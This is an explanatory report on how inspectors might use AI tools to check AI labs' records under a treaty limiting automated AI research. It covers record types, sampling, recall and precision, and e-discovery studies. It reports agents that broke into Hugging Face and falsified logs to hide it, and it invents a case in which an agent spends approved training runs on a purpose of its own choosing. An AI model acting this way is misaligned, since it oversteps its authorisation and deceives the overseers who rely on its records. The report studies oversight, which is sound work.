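# Using AI tools to review AI lab records in treaty inspections

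## What would inspectors be looking for, and in which records?

Arms control agreements usually come with verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. If a treaty limited how far AI systems may carry out AI research by themselves, much of the verification would consist of reading a lab's records, the stored traces of its work. Inspectors sent by a rival state or an international body (the inspecting party) would use these records to judge whether the lab and the state responsible for it (the inspected party) had complied. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes inspections of this kind, with AI models doing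 part of the reading. No such inspection has yet taken place.

### Automated AI research

The language models behind current AI systems take in and produce text as tokens, which are chunks the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. An agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, so that it can act as well as write. A person gives it a goal, and the model writes a first action, such as a command to run a program. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the whole text and writes the next action. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A transcript is the stored sequence of instructions, reasoning, actions and results from one run, and for a long task it can be longer than a book.

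Automated AI research means using agents for the work that produces new AI systems: thinking up an experiment, writing the code, running it, reading the results and deciding what to try next. It ranges from an agent fixing a bug at a researcher's request, which few people would want a treaty to cover, to a group of agents choosing its own experiments and training its own successors. A commentary in AI Frontiers describes the fear as an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems repeatedly design smarter AI systems, too fast for people to oversee the process or step in. The same commentary reports that on 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

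### What a treaty might restrict

AI Frontiers lists several restrictions that inspectors could enforce. Labs might have to limit how long an agent works on its own and bar agents from high-stakes actions, such as starting a training run (which creates or alters a model, often on thousands of chips) or authorising the release of a new model. Inspectors could monitor how much computing power a lab spends on internal inference, which means running existing models, including agents, for the lab's own purposes. They could also check whether the jobs that use the most computing power are meant to make models more capable. A wider treaty might also limit post-training, the further training a model gets after its first long run on general data. Inspectors would then measure how much a model had improved and disallow its release if the gain was too large.

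These rules all need precise definitions before anyone can apply them. A limit of eight hours of unsupervised work needs a definition of supervision that settles whether the clock restarts when an engineer glances at the screen and types "continue". A cap on internal computing needs a way to count a model that serves customers in the morning and runs experiments at night. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even robust verification of a technical rule leaves open whether the rule deals with the danger that motivated it.

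### One rule and the records behind it

Take the rule "no agent may start a training run without human approval". At least six kinds of record bear on it.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log (the scheduler is the software that queues jobs and assigns chips to them) | That a job began, when, on how many chips and under which account | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |
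| Approval form or ticket | That a named person agreed to something at a certain time | Whether the job that ran is the job the person agreed to |
| Code repository | The program and settings for the run, with a history of changes | Whether the settings changed again at launch |
| Agent transcript | The agent's instructions and the command that submitted the job | Whether somebody gave permission elsewhere |
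| Staff messages | Informal permission, and the reasons for the run | What a loosely worded message covered; anything that people settled aloud |
| Computing data (chip use, power, network traffic) | That chips were busy in a way typical of training | Who decided to start, and why |

An invented case shows how a lab's records can support different conclusions when read separately. At 2:14 in the morning, a training job starts on 512 chips under the account of an engineer who is asleep. From the scheduler log alone, this looks like a violation. But the ticket system holds her approval from the previous afternoon for up to forty short runs comparing different settings, so an inspector who read only the ticket would conclude that the lab had complied. The transcript shows that the agent stopped the comparison after run 31, concluded that a different mixture of training data looked more promising,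 and used the nine remaining runs on that. The code history confirms the change. In a message thread from the same week, the engineer's manager had told her to let the agent follow up on anything interesting.

Every record in the case is genuine, but whether a human approved run 32 still depends on the treaty's rules. The treaty may or may not accept advance approval for a batch of runs, or let that approval stand if the purpose changes. The answer also depends on what counts as a training run. Labs constantly start small runs to test a piece of code or adjust a model slightly, and requiring a signature for each would add little oversight. Some size threshold seems unavoidable, and inspectors would then need the computing data to tell which runs were above it.

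Inspectors also have to match the records to each other. This is quick if the approval ticket carries the job's number. Otherwise, they have to compare times and wording across systems that different teams built for different purposes. A treaty could avoid much of this work by requiring each run above the threshold to carry the number of its approval, and by treating a missing number as a breach in itself. Nuclear non-proliferation offers a loose precedent. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors there can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. An AI treaty could define such refusal as a procedural violation.

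Records also differ in who can alter them. An engineer can write a ticket after the fact, and an agent with wide enough permissions can edit a log. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, then tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. So a record that the agent under examination could not have altered, such as a power reading from separate equipment, is worth having even though it is far less detailed than a transcript.

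### Whole-Lab Inspection

The AI Frontiers commentary of 5 August 2026 proposes a scheme called Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to company communications, worklogs, code repositories and computing data, which the commentary compares to the view of a company's chief of information security. They would also tour the facilities, question employees and examine the hardware. The commentary argues that the scheme needs no new monitoring equipment because the companies already monitor themselves. Most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they keep logs of experiments and submitted jobs to track computing use and archive their research. An inspection regime would mostly have to bring these systems together and give inspectors permission to read them.

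One objection is that no company or government would open its most valuable research to a rival. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already leaking. Staff move between labs and publish their work, breakthroughs circulate on company chat, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into the network. This is probably right about some secrets, but an inspector with lawful access would get everything at once and in order, while a thief gets only part of the material, late, and can't be sure it includes the important part. A government that loses secrets to spies may therefore still refuse to hand over the rest.

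A second objection concerns projects that the lab never shows to the inspectors, and for these the commentary relies on counting chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so auditors could compare the makers' production and sales records with the computing power that each side has declared, using satellite images and electricity data to help find gaps. Counting chips at the factory may well be feasible, but it is harder to know where they went afterwards. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

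Checking worklogs takes more searching and judgment than counting warheads. The commentary closes by arguing that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check worklogs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. Two competent people who count the same warheads get the same number, but they could reasonably disagree after reading the records of run 32, which they would first have to find among everything else the lab did that month.

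Earlier work on verification mostly avoids this problem by choosing rules that require less reading. Scher and Thiergart's three example goals are locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and checking that the results of tests on a model are authentic. They do want inspectors on site, largely as a substitute for technical methods that are not ready. To locate chips, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking a state's declared uses of computing power and making sure there are no undeclared ones. They propose six layers: security features in the chips, two sorts of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They design the whole scheme around confidentiality, limiting it to projects that use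 thousands of chips for months and preferring methods that confirm a claim about a model without exposing the model. None of the six layers involves inspectors reading a lab's messages and worklogs.

Checking chips and electricity use may be enough to enforce a rule about the size of a training run, since larger runs use more of both. It isn't enough for a rule about human approval, because a run that an agent started on its own uses the same chips and power as one a person approved. Restricting automated research specifically, and not just large-scale computing, therefore requires inspecting the records of who decided what.

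### Handing the reading to an AI

AI Frontiers briefly suggests that inspectors "might direct a company's own AI agents, or trusted external AIs" to search the company's data for possible violations, which people would then examine. The commentary does not discuss how inspectors would know what the agents had missed, or why they should rely on agents that the inspected party built and runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides might use an AI system they trust, mainly for testing models, but say this would require the technology to develop favourably. The nearest thing to a trial so far is an outside investigation at OpenAI in 2026.

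Any AI model that reads the records is limited by its context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at one time. Its instructions and its own notes take up part of that window. When the records exceed the window, the model has to read them in portions or search for the parts that look useful. In run 32, the ticket might turn up in one portion and the transcript in another, and neither looks suspicious alone.

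Two measures describe how well a review has gone. Recall is the share of all relevant records that the review finds. Precision is the share of the flagged records that are in fact relevant. Suppose a lab hands over a million records, of which 200 bear on a violation, and an AI model flags 500, including 150 of the 200. Then

recall = 150 / 200 = 75%

precision = 150 / 500 = 30%

The inspectors read 500 records to get 150 useful ones, and they miss another 50 among the 999,500 that nobody reads. A model can easily do well on either precision or recall by doing badly on the other. One that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.02%, and the inspectors would have to read all million records. Plain accuracy, the share of records that the model sorts correctly, is no help here because a model that flagged nothing would sort 99.98% of them correctly.

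Low precision wastes the inspectors' time and exposes more of the lab's unrelated work than necessary. Low recall can let a violation through, though perhaps less often than the model misses a single record, because a violation usually leaves more than one trace. If a forbidden run left five relevant records and the model had an independent 75% chance of finding each, it would miss all five only about once in a thousand times. The real chance is probably higher, because whatever makes a model overlook one record, such as an unfamiliar project name, is likely to make it overlook the others too. A lab that meant to cheat would have good reason to keep its records in a way that causes this.

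### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No treaty restricting automated AI research appears to be in force, and the talks between the United States and China have a much narrower aim. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they agreed later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI-related incidents. The next round was due in November.

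In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose of the US-China AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The ChinaTechNews report *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Experts who spoke to VOA also expected a mechanism for reporting incidents, but no comprehensive governance of AI. With an incident channel, each government decides what to tell the other. Giving inspectors access to a lab's records would be a far larger demand because it would take away much of that choice.

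Trump and Xi did reach one understanding somewhat similar to the rule about training runs. According to Bessent, they agreed in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should go ahead on an AI system's decision without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

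It is unclear whether the November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as the 27th. Gilad Abiri's column in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), appeared on the 24th with a note that the meeting was still set for that month. Meanwhile, relations over chips had worsened. Washington had introduced new controls against smuggling and against Chinese companies renting advanced chips in third countries, and on 4 December, A News reports, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain".

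## Could people review the records without AI?

Inspectors without AI could still use ordinary software to sort a list of jobs by size, match approval numbers to training runs, or search for a word. But they would have to read the records themselves, and the amount of reading would depend mainly on how much work the lab gives to AI agents.

### How much there is to read

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second monitor reviews the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review.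 About 50 cases a week reach a person.

At five seconds per decision, a person would need about 1.4 million hours to review one month's decisions, or some 770 working years of 1,800 hours each. Even the flagged transcripts would be too many for most inspectorates. At ten minutes per transcript, each week's flagged transcripts would occupy about 420 people full time. Anthropic, which knows its own systems and has strong reasons to monitor them, still uses software for nearly all of this reading.

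But the number of transcripts is a poor guide to the amount of text. The second monitor flags one or two cases in every 1,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If those cases are transcripts, Anthropic produces 50 to 100 million of them a week. A billion decisions a month is only about 230 million a week, or two to five per transcript, so either most of these transcripts are very short or the second monitor covers much more than the one platform.

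Transcripts from long tasks are another matter. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked through about 1,300 of them after agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes each one as extremely long, but OpenAI withheld some of the quantitative detail. Suppose they averaged three million tokens, with three words to every four tokens, and that a person reads 250 words a minute:

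1,300 × 3 million tokens = 3.9 billion tokens, or about 2.9 billion words

2.9 billion words ÷ 250 words a minute = about 195,000 hours

195,000 hours ÷ 1,800 hours a year = about 108 working years

The three million figure is a guess. If the real average were a tenth of that, one person would still need about 11 years to read the transcripts, which came from a single incident. A practised reader would skip much of the text, such as long program output, but would have to decide what was safe to skip.

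Past weapons inspections involved much less text. In December 2002, Iraq gave United Nations inspectors a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. At 300 words a page, one person could read that in about six weeks. Within two months Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Security Council that most of it reprinted earlier documents and that it settled none of the open questions. The inspectors had faced a bigger job in August 1995. Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq then handed over crates of weapons documents from a chicken farm. The collection ran to hundreds of thousands of pages, which one person would need several years to read but a team could read in months.

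OpenAI's figures allow another estimate of the volume. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour agent shifts for every day a human researcher worked, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Much of that amount can go to models rereading earlier text, which gives an inspector nothing new to review. If a tenth of the $600 paid for new text, at $25 per million tokens, the median researcher's agents would write about 1.8 million words a day. Fifteen people would each have to read for eight hours a day to keep up with that one researcher.

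The volume of records is also growing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) measures the same growth by the market price of the usage. A year of monthly doubling would multiply the amount to read by about 4,000. That probably won't happen, if only because labs have a limited number of chips, but a treaty that fixed the number of inspectors at signing could have far too few a year later.

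Inspectors also could not assume that someone at the lab had already read the records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model Claude writes more of it.

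A treaty that restricted automated research would reduce the number of transcripts, since these figures come from labs under no such limit. But the reduction would have to be drastic for inspectors to read them all. A hundred inspectors who did nothing but read could cover about 2.7 billion words a year, slightly less than the estimate for the 1,300 transcripts. If the treaty allowed labs to use agents at all for ordinary programming, inspectors could read only a small part of what the agents wrote and would need some way to choose which part.

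### Reading a random sample

The simplest way to choose is at random. Suppose that a share p of all records show a violation, and that inspectors read n records. Each record has a chance of 1 − p of being innocent, so the chance that all n are innocent is (1 − p)^n. Therefore

chance of seeing at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a small fraction p of the records show a violation, inspectors need to read about 3/p randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If one record in a thousand shows a violation, they need to read about 3,000. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or about three weeks for four people. If the rate is one in a million, they need to read about three million records, which takes 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 working years.

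The size of the whole collection hardly matters in this calculation so long as it is much larger than the sample. Three thousand records are enough to detect violations that appear in one record in a thousand, whether the lab holds a million records or a billion. This makes sampling a good check on widespread violations. A lab that broke a treaty by handing most of its research to agents would leave traces in a large share of its transcripts, and a few hundred might be enough to expose it. Repeated inspections also help. If each monthly sample has a 10% chance of catching a continuing violation, the chance of catching it within a year is about 72%.

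A clean sample shows only that violations are rare. If inspectors checked 3,000 randomly chosen records and found nothing wrong, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate of violations was below about one in a thousand. In a collection of 50 million transcripts, there could still be up to 50,000 violations. Some rules also forbid acts that would matter even if they happened only once. If a lab carried out 20,000 training runs in a year and one was forbidden, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have a 15% chance of including it.

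The formula also holds only if readers recognise every violation they see. If they miss half, they need a sample twice as large. Long transcripts make this difficult, because a transcript of three million tokens takes about 150 hours to read in full, and inspectors who read only a few pages may easily miss the part that matters. Inspectors also need to draw the sample from a complete list, because they cannot select a record that the lab left off it.

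It would be better for inspectors to pick training runs at random and collect every record that bears on each one than to sample individual records. In the invented case of run 32, where an agent used leftover approved runs for a purpose of its own, a sample of individual records might have included the approval ticket, which was in order. If one run in a hundred lacked proper approval, checking about 300 runs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the records for each run took an hour to review, two people could do this in a month.

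### Starting with the largest jobs

Inspectors could also rank jobs by the computing power they used and start with the largest, as AI Frontiers suggests. This works well if a few jobs account for most of the computing.

Suppose a lab runs 100,000 jobs a month, and the largest 200 take up most of its chip time. At two hours per job, three inspectors could review all 200 each month, reading the ticket and the code and questioning the engineer responsible. They could also check the lab's list of jobs against power readings. This kind of inspection would make an unapproved training run on thousands of chips very difficult to hide.

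If inspectors ranked computing jobs by size and reviewed only the largest, they would miss most small experiments. Researchers usually try an idea on a small model before they use a large amount of computing on it, and a group of AI agents could do a great deal of forbidden research at that stage. Each experiment would be far down the list, even if the agents had chosen all of them without human involvement. Ranking by project or account as well as by job would help, because many small jobs would add up to a large total. But a lab may give its agents and human researchers the same accounts, and the totals would not show whether agents or people had chosen the experiments.

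Even for the largest jobs, people may disagree about what the computing was for. Anthropic said that 6% of its research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, and so considered its figure conservative. A lab under a treaty that restricted only capability research would have good reason to count such work as safety work. Inspectors would need a rule for these cases and enough technical knowledge to apply it, but with only a few hundred jobs to classify, they could at least argue about each one.

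### Searching for words

Lawyers have faced a similar problem for decades, because a large lawsuit can involve far more documents than they want to read. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports the classic test of keyword search. The test used STAIRS, an IBM program that could find any word or combination of words in a collection, to search just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company had assembled to defend itself in court. The case concerned the construction of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system and was worth $237 million, according to *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996).

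Two lawyers who had worked on the case from the start wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals turned these into searches and sent back what they found, and the lawyers could ask for further searches as often as they liked. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents that the searches had not returned and asked the lawyers to judge whether they were relevant, without telling them where the documents came from.

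Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, average recall was 20%. The best search found 79% of the relevant documents and the worst found under 3%. These figures are upper estimates, because the researchers looked for missed documents only in parts of the collection where they expected to find many. Precision averaged 79%, which helps to explain the lawyers' confidence, since most of what they saw was useful and they couldn't see what the searches had missed.

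The searches failed mainly because people use different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" together with some names. Many relevant documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and people who might have been to blame tended to choose the milder words. For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that turned up relevant documents. The researchers also spent over 40 hours following one device through the collection under five different names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

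Narrowing a search makes this worse. A common word could return more than 10,000 documents, so a searcher would add a second word to get a manageable number. But a relevant document then turns up only if the searcher thinks of both words and the document contains both. Blair and Maron give an example in which the searcher has a 60% chance of choosing the first word and a 50% chance of choosing the second, while 70% and 60% of relevant documents contain them. If all of these are independent, the chance of finding a given document is

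0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12.6%

Searches of larger collections have to be narrowed more, so recall tends to fall as collections grow. Earlier tests with more encouraging results had used fewer than 760 documents. A government that tested keyword search on one small project's records could therefore greatly overestimate how well it would work on a larger collection.

A study of 1970s litigation may apply only partly to an AI lab, because some lab records suit keyword search much better than lawyers' letters do. A scheduler log has fixed fields, so a search for a job number will find every entry that contains it. Agent transcripts include the exact commands the agent gave, so inspectors could find many attempts to start a training run by searching for the usual command. Staff messages are closer to the documents in the lawsuit. For example, the manager's message in the case of run 32 gave an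 important permission, but it could have done so without using the words "approve" or "training run".

Agents can also invent vocabulary that outsiders don't know. The OpenAI agents used the term "PHASEONE" on their message board, and METR's investigators first took it for a stage in a project. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A keyword search for "PHASEONE" would easily have found the messages that used it, but a reader who took it for a project stage would still have misread them.

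The lawyers were good at judging documents. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again without telling them, their judgments were almost perfectly consistent. But they struggled to find the relevant documents, and IBM had also been too optimistic about that. According to Blair, the company cited internal studies in which STAIRS achieved recall of 80 to 90%. The information scientist Gerard Salton replied to the 1985 study that its low recall was typical of retrieval systems then in use, and even rather good. If he was right, the choice of program was not the main problem.

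### Which rules people could check

Some questions about a lab don't require much reading of raw records. In November 2026, METR used internal data and staff interviews to conclude that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data included test scores for unreleased models, and that METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Inspectors could use the same approach to judge roughly how automated a lab had become. But Anthropic had invited METR in, and a lab with a forbidden project could leave it out of the data and keep the people who worked on it out of the interviews.

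For more specific rules, the answer depends mostly on how many cases inspectors have to examine and whether each case leaves a short record that people can find without searching transcripts.

| Rule | What inspectors could do without AI | Could people check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve every training run above a set size | List the runs from computing data, match approval numbers with ordinary software, and examine a sample in full | Yes, if the list is complete |
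| Only a person may authorise the release of a model | Examine every release and question the people who signed | Yes, because releases are few |
| Internal use of models must stay below a set amount of computing | Compare the lab's accounts with chip and power data | Mostly, though they would have to separate internal use from service to customers |
| The largest jobs must not be for capability research | Have experts study the few hundred largest jobs each month | Partly, because purposes can be mixed |
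| Agents may work alone for only a limited time | Calculate the gaps between human messages from their times, and read a sample | Partly, because a message doesn't prove that anyone was supervising |
| Agents may not choose their own research direction | Read a random sample of transcripts and interview researchers | Only if violations are common |
| No agent may try to evade the lab's controls | Read transcripts | No, if attempts are rare |

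A treaty could avoid the last two rules and rely on approvals, which people can count. But approval could become a formality. An engineer might sign for forty runs in an afternoon without reading any of the plans, and the number of approvals would still match the number of runs. Inspectors could ask her to explain a few of the runs, and they might notice that she had spent ten seconds on each form. To learn whether she or the agent had decided what to try, they would have to read the transcripts from the days before she signed.

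## How does AI-assisted review work, and how is its accuracy measured?

An AI reviewer could read all the engineer's transcripts from the days before the signing, and everyone else's too. Before relying on it, inspectors would need to know how much it misses. Lawyers have dealt with this problem for more than a decade, since they began using software to choose which documents in a lawsuit people should read. They call the practice technology-assisted review and have a fairly settled routine for it. *TAR 1 Reference Model* (Emory, Pickens and Louis, 2024) applies the same routine to language models.

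### The steps of a review

To check the rule that no agent may start a large training run without human approval, inspectors first fix the set of records. They agree with the lab on dates and systems, then copy everything and count the records, so that nobody can add or remove one during the review. A recall figure means little if the set keeps changing. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for people who study AI agents, recommends putting the records into a database and mentions removing incomplete runs. Inspectors should probably keep incomplete runs, since somebody could have cut those transcripts short.

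Next, the inspectors write down what counts as a violation. "Without human approval" is too vague for a person or a model to apply consistently. Inspectors might instead instruct the AI reviewer to flag any transcript in which an agent submits a job above the size threshold and no approval number appears, or in which the agent changes the purpose of a run after a person has approved it. The second condition would catch run 32.

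The inspectors then try the definition on a few hundred records. Two people judge each record separately, and if they often disagree, the definition needs more work. The inspectors run the tool on the same records, correct its instructions, and test it again on new ones, because instructions adjusted to fit one set of records will seem more accurate on that set than they really are. Dubois and colleagues warn against skipping manual reading. When they searched for transcripts in which an agent had refused part of a cybersecurity task, their keyword search missed clear refusals that they found by reading.

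The tool now goes through the whole set. A language model reads each record, or each portion of a long one, and assigns it a category such as "relevant" or "marginal", usually with reasons. Older software scores each record by its similarity to records people have already judged. In either case the inspectors choose a cut-off, and a lower one raises recall but gives them more to read.

People read each flagged record and confirm or reject it. For a training run, they would also look up the approval ticket, the scheduler entry and any messages about the run.

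To estimate what the tool missed, the inspectors draw an elusion sample, a random selection of the unflagged records, and read those too. WilmerHale's *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology Assisted Review* (2026) describes this as a common way for lawyers to validate a review. If 0.1% of the sample is relevant, about 0.1% of all unflagged records probably are too. It is better to mix the sample with flagged records before anyone reads it, since people who know the tool didn't flag a record may expect to find nothing.

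Finally, the inspectors decide whether to stop. If the tool seems to have missed too much, they can lower the cut-off or rewrite the definition, and then they need a new sample. But checking again and again and stopping at the first good result introduces a bias, because some results are good by luck. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, work this out for a simple case. Reviewers set aside a random sample of n relevant documents, go through the collection, and stop when they have come across half of the sample, hoping that they have also found half of all the relevant documents. In a large collection, the average recall at that point is

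1/2 × n/(n + 1)

With ten documents in the sample, this is about 45% instead of 50%. The shortfall shrinks with more documents, but inspectors looking for rare violations would have very few relevant records in any sample. Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how many of the sampled documents the review must find, and setting that number high enough to allow for luck.

### Software against human reviewers in 2009

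*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the classic comparison with human reviewers. It uses data from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference, an annual trial of search methods run by a US government standards institute. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, for documents relevant to invented legal requests. Law students and professional document reviewers judged samples of about 7,000 documents for each request. A team that disagreed with a reviewer could appeal to a senior lawyer, whose decision was final.

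Grossman and Cormack compared the human reviewers with five results from two of the teams. H5, a commercial firm, wrote many narrow searches that each caught a few documents. A team from the University of Waterloo adapted a spam-filtering program. Team members first judged some documents found by ordinary searching. The program learned from these judgments and then showed them the documents most likely to be relevant, which they reviewed at about three seconds each. Neither team used a language model. On average, the two teams read 1.9% of the collection for each request.

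| Subject of the request | Recall, with software | Recall, human reviewers | Precision, with software | Precision, human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
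| Fantasy football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall is not statistically significant, and it comes from two of the five requests. Grossman and Cormack also chose these two teams out of eleven because they seemed most likely to show that software could beat people, and one of the two authors had worked on the Waterloo entry. The results show what skilled users could do with 2009 software, which may be much more than an ordinary user could do.

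The request about destroying documents most resembles a treaty inspection. Professional reviewers found only 37% of the relevant documents, and many of their mistakes were plain oversights. One reviewer rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until eleven that morning. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that reviewers had missed on this request and the football one. They judged 65% relevant on any reasonable reading, another 31% relevant under the written guidelines, which the reviewers had misapplied, and the remaining 4% debatable. The reviewers might have done worse on the full collection, where relevant documents were rarer than in the samples, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

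Investigators have since used AI on much larger collections. The UK's Serious Fraud Office received about 30 million documents from the engine maker Rolls-Royce during a bribery investigation. The agency's *AI powered ‘Robo-Lawyer’ helps step up the SFO’s fight against economic crime* (2018) states that its program could process more than half a million documents a day, enough to finish the collection in about two months, and that it worked 2,000 times faster than a human lawyer. The task was narrow, however. According to Computer Weekly's *SFO expands use of AI after successful trial in Rolls-Royce investigation*, the agency used the program, RAVN, to find confidential, legally protected communications between lawyers and clients. The agency claims a lower error rate than lawyers achieve alone, but its announcement gives no figures for errors or recall. The case is therefore good evidence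 that software can handle the volume, but it doesn't show how much the software misses. An inspected party might well want a similar filter to hold back trade secrets unrelated to the treaty.

### Tests of language models

In 2026, the law firm Redgrave compared two ways of reviewing about 45,000 documents from the litigation over opioid painkillers. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that one review used Relativity aiR, which is built on a language model, and the other used the same company's older learning software with a team of 24 people. The first took 18 hours of lawyers' time and the second 1,123 hours. Relevance was difficult to judge because, as Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR*, a document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard of US rules on marketing medicines and controlled substances. This is closer to the judgments treaty inspectors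 would make than a search for a topic is.

An expert who had not seen the tool's decisions judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Measured against his judgments, the language model had a recall of 87.7% (95% interval 77.9% to 94.2%) and a precision of 28.6%. The human team had a recall of 64.4% (interval 52.3% to 75.3%) and a precision of 39.2%.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argue that nobody should compare these recall figures directly. For the language model, a flag was enough for a document to count as found. In the other review, the older software had to select the document and a contract lawyer then had to agree that it was relevant. The apparent advantage disappears if both reviews follow the same rule:

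| Who decides | Recall, language model | Recall, older software |
|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 88% | 97% |
| The software, then the contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the older software had sent about three quarters of the collection to people for review. The lower row matters a great deal for inspections because the lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and so lost much of what either program had found. Inspectors should have a second person reread a sample of the records that the first reader rejected.

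The team's own quality check did not reveal the problem. According to Cameron, the team followed standard practice by sampling the documents it had set aside, and concluded that it had found 100% of the relevant material. When a lawyer wrongly rejected a document, the software learned from the mistake, and the check could not detect it. The 64% figure came from the expert's random sample of the whole collection. An elusion sample could go wrong in the same way if it covers only the documents the software left unflagged, or if it relies on the same readers as the main review.

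When the researchers showed the expert the language model's reasons in 151 close cases, he changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant and moved six more to borderline. He may have overlooked something in these documents, or the model's reasons may merely have been persuasive. Cameron points out that the study had no second expert to determine which. Inspectors could write down their own judgments before seeing the model's, to reduce the risk of being misled by it.

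Disagreement on this scale is normal. The expert and the contract lawyers agreed on only 32% of the opioid documents that at least one of them called relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which the same measure of agreement between professional reviewers ranged from 16% to 35%. One archivist judged the same records twice, and his two sets of judgments scored 60% to 81% on this measure. A recall figure therefore depends on whose judgment counts as correct. Experts from two rival states could easily give the same tool very different scores even if both acted in good faith.

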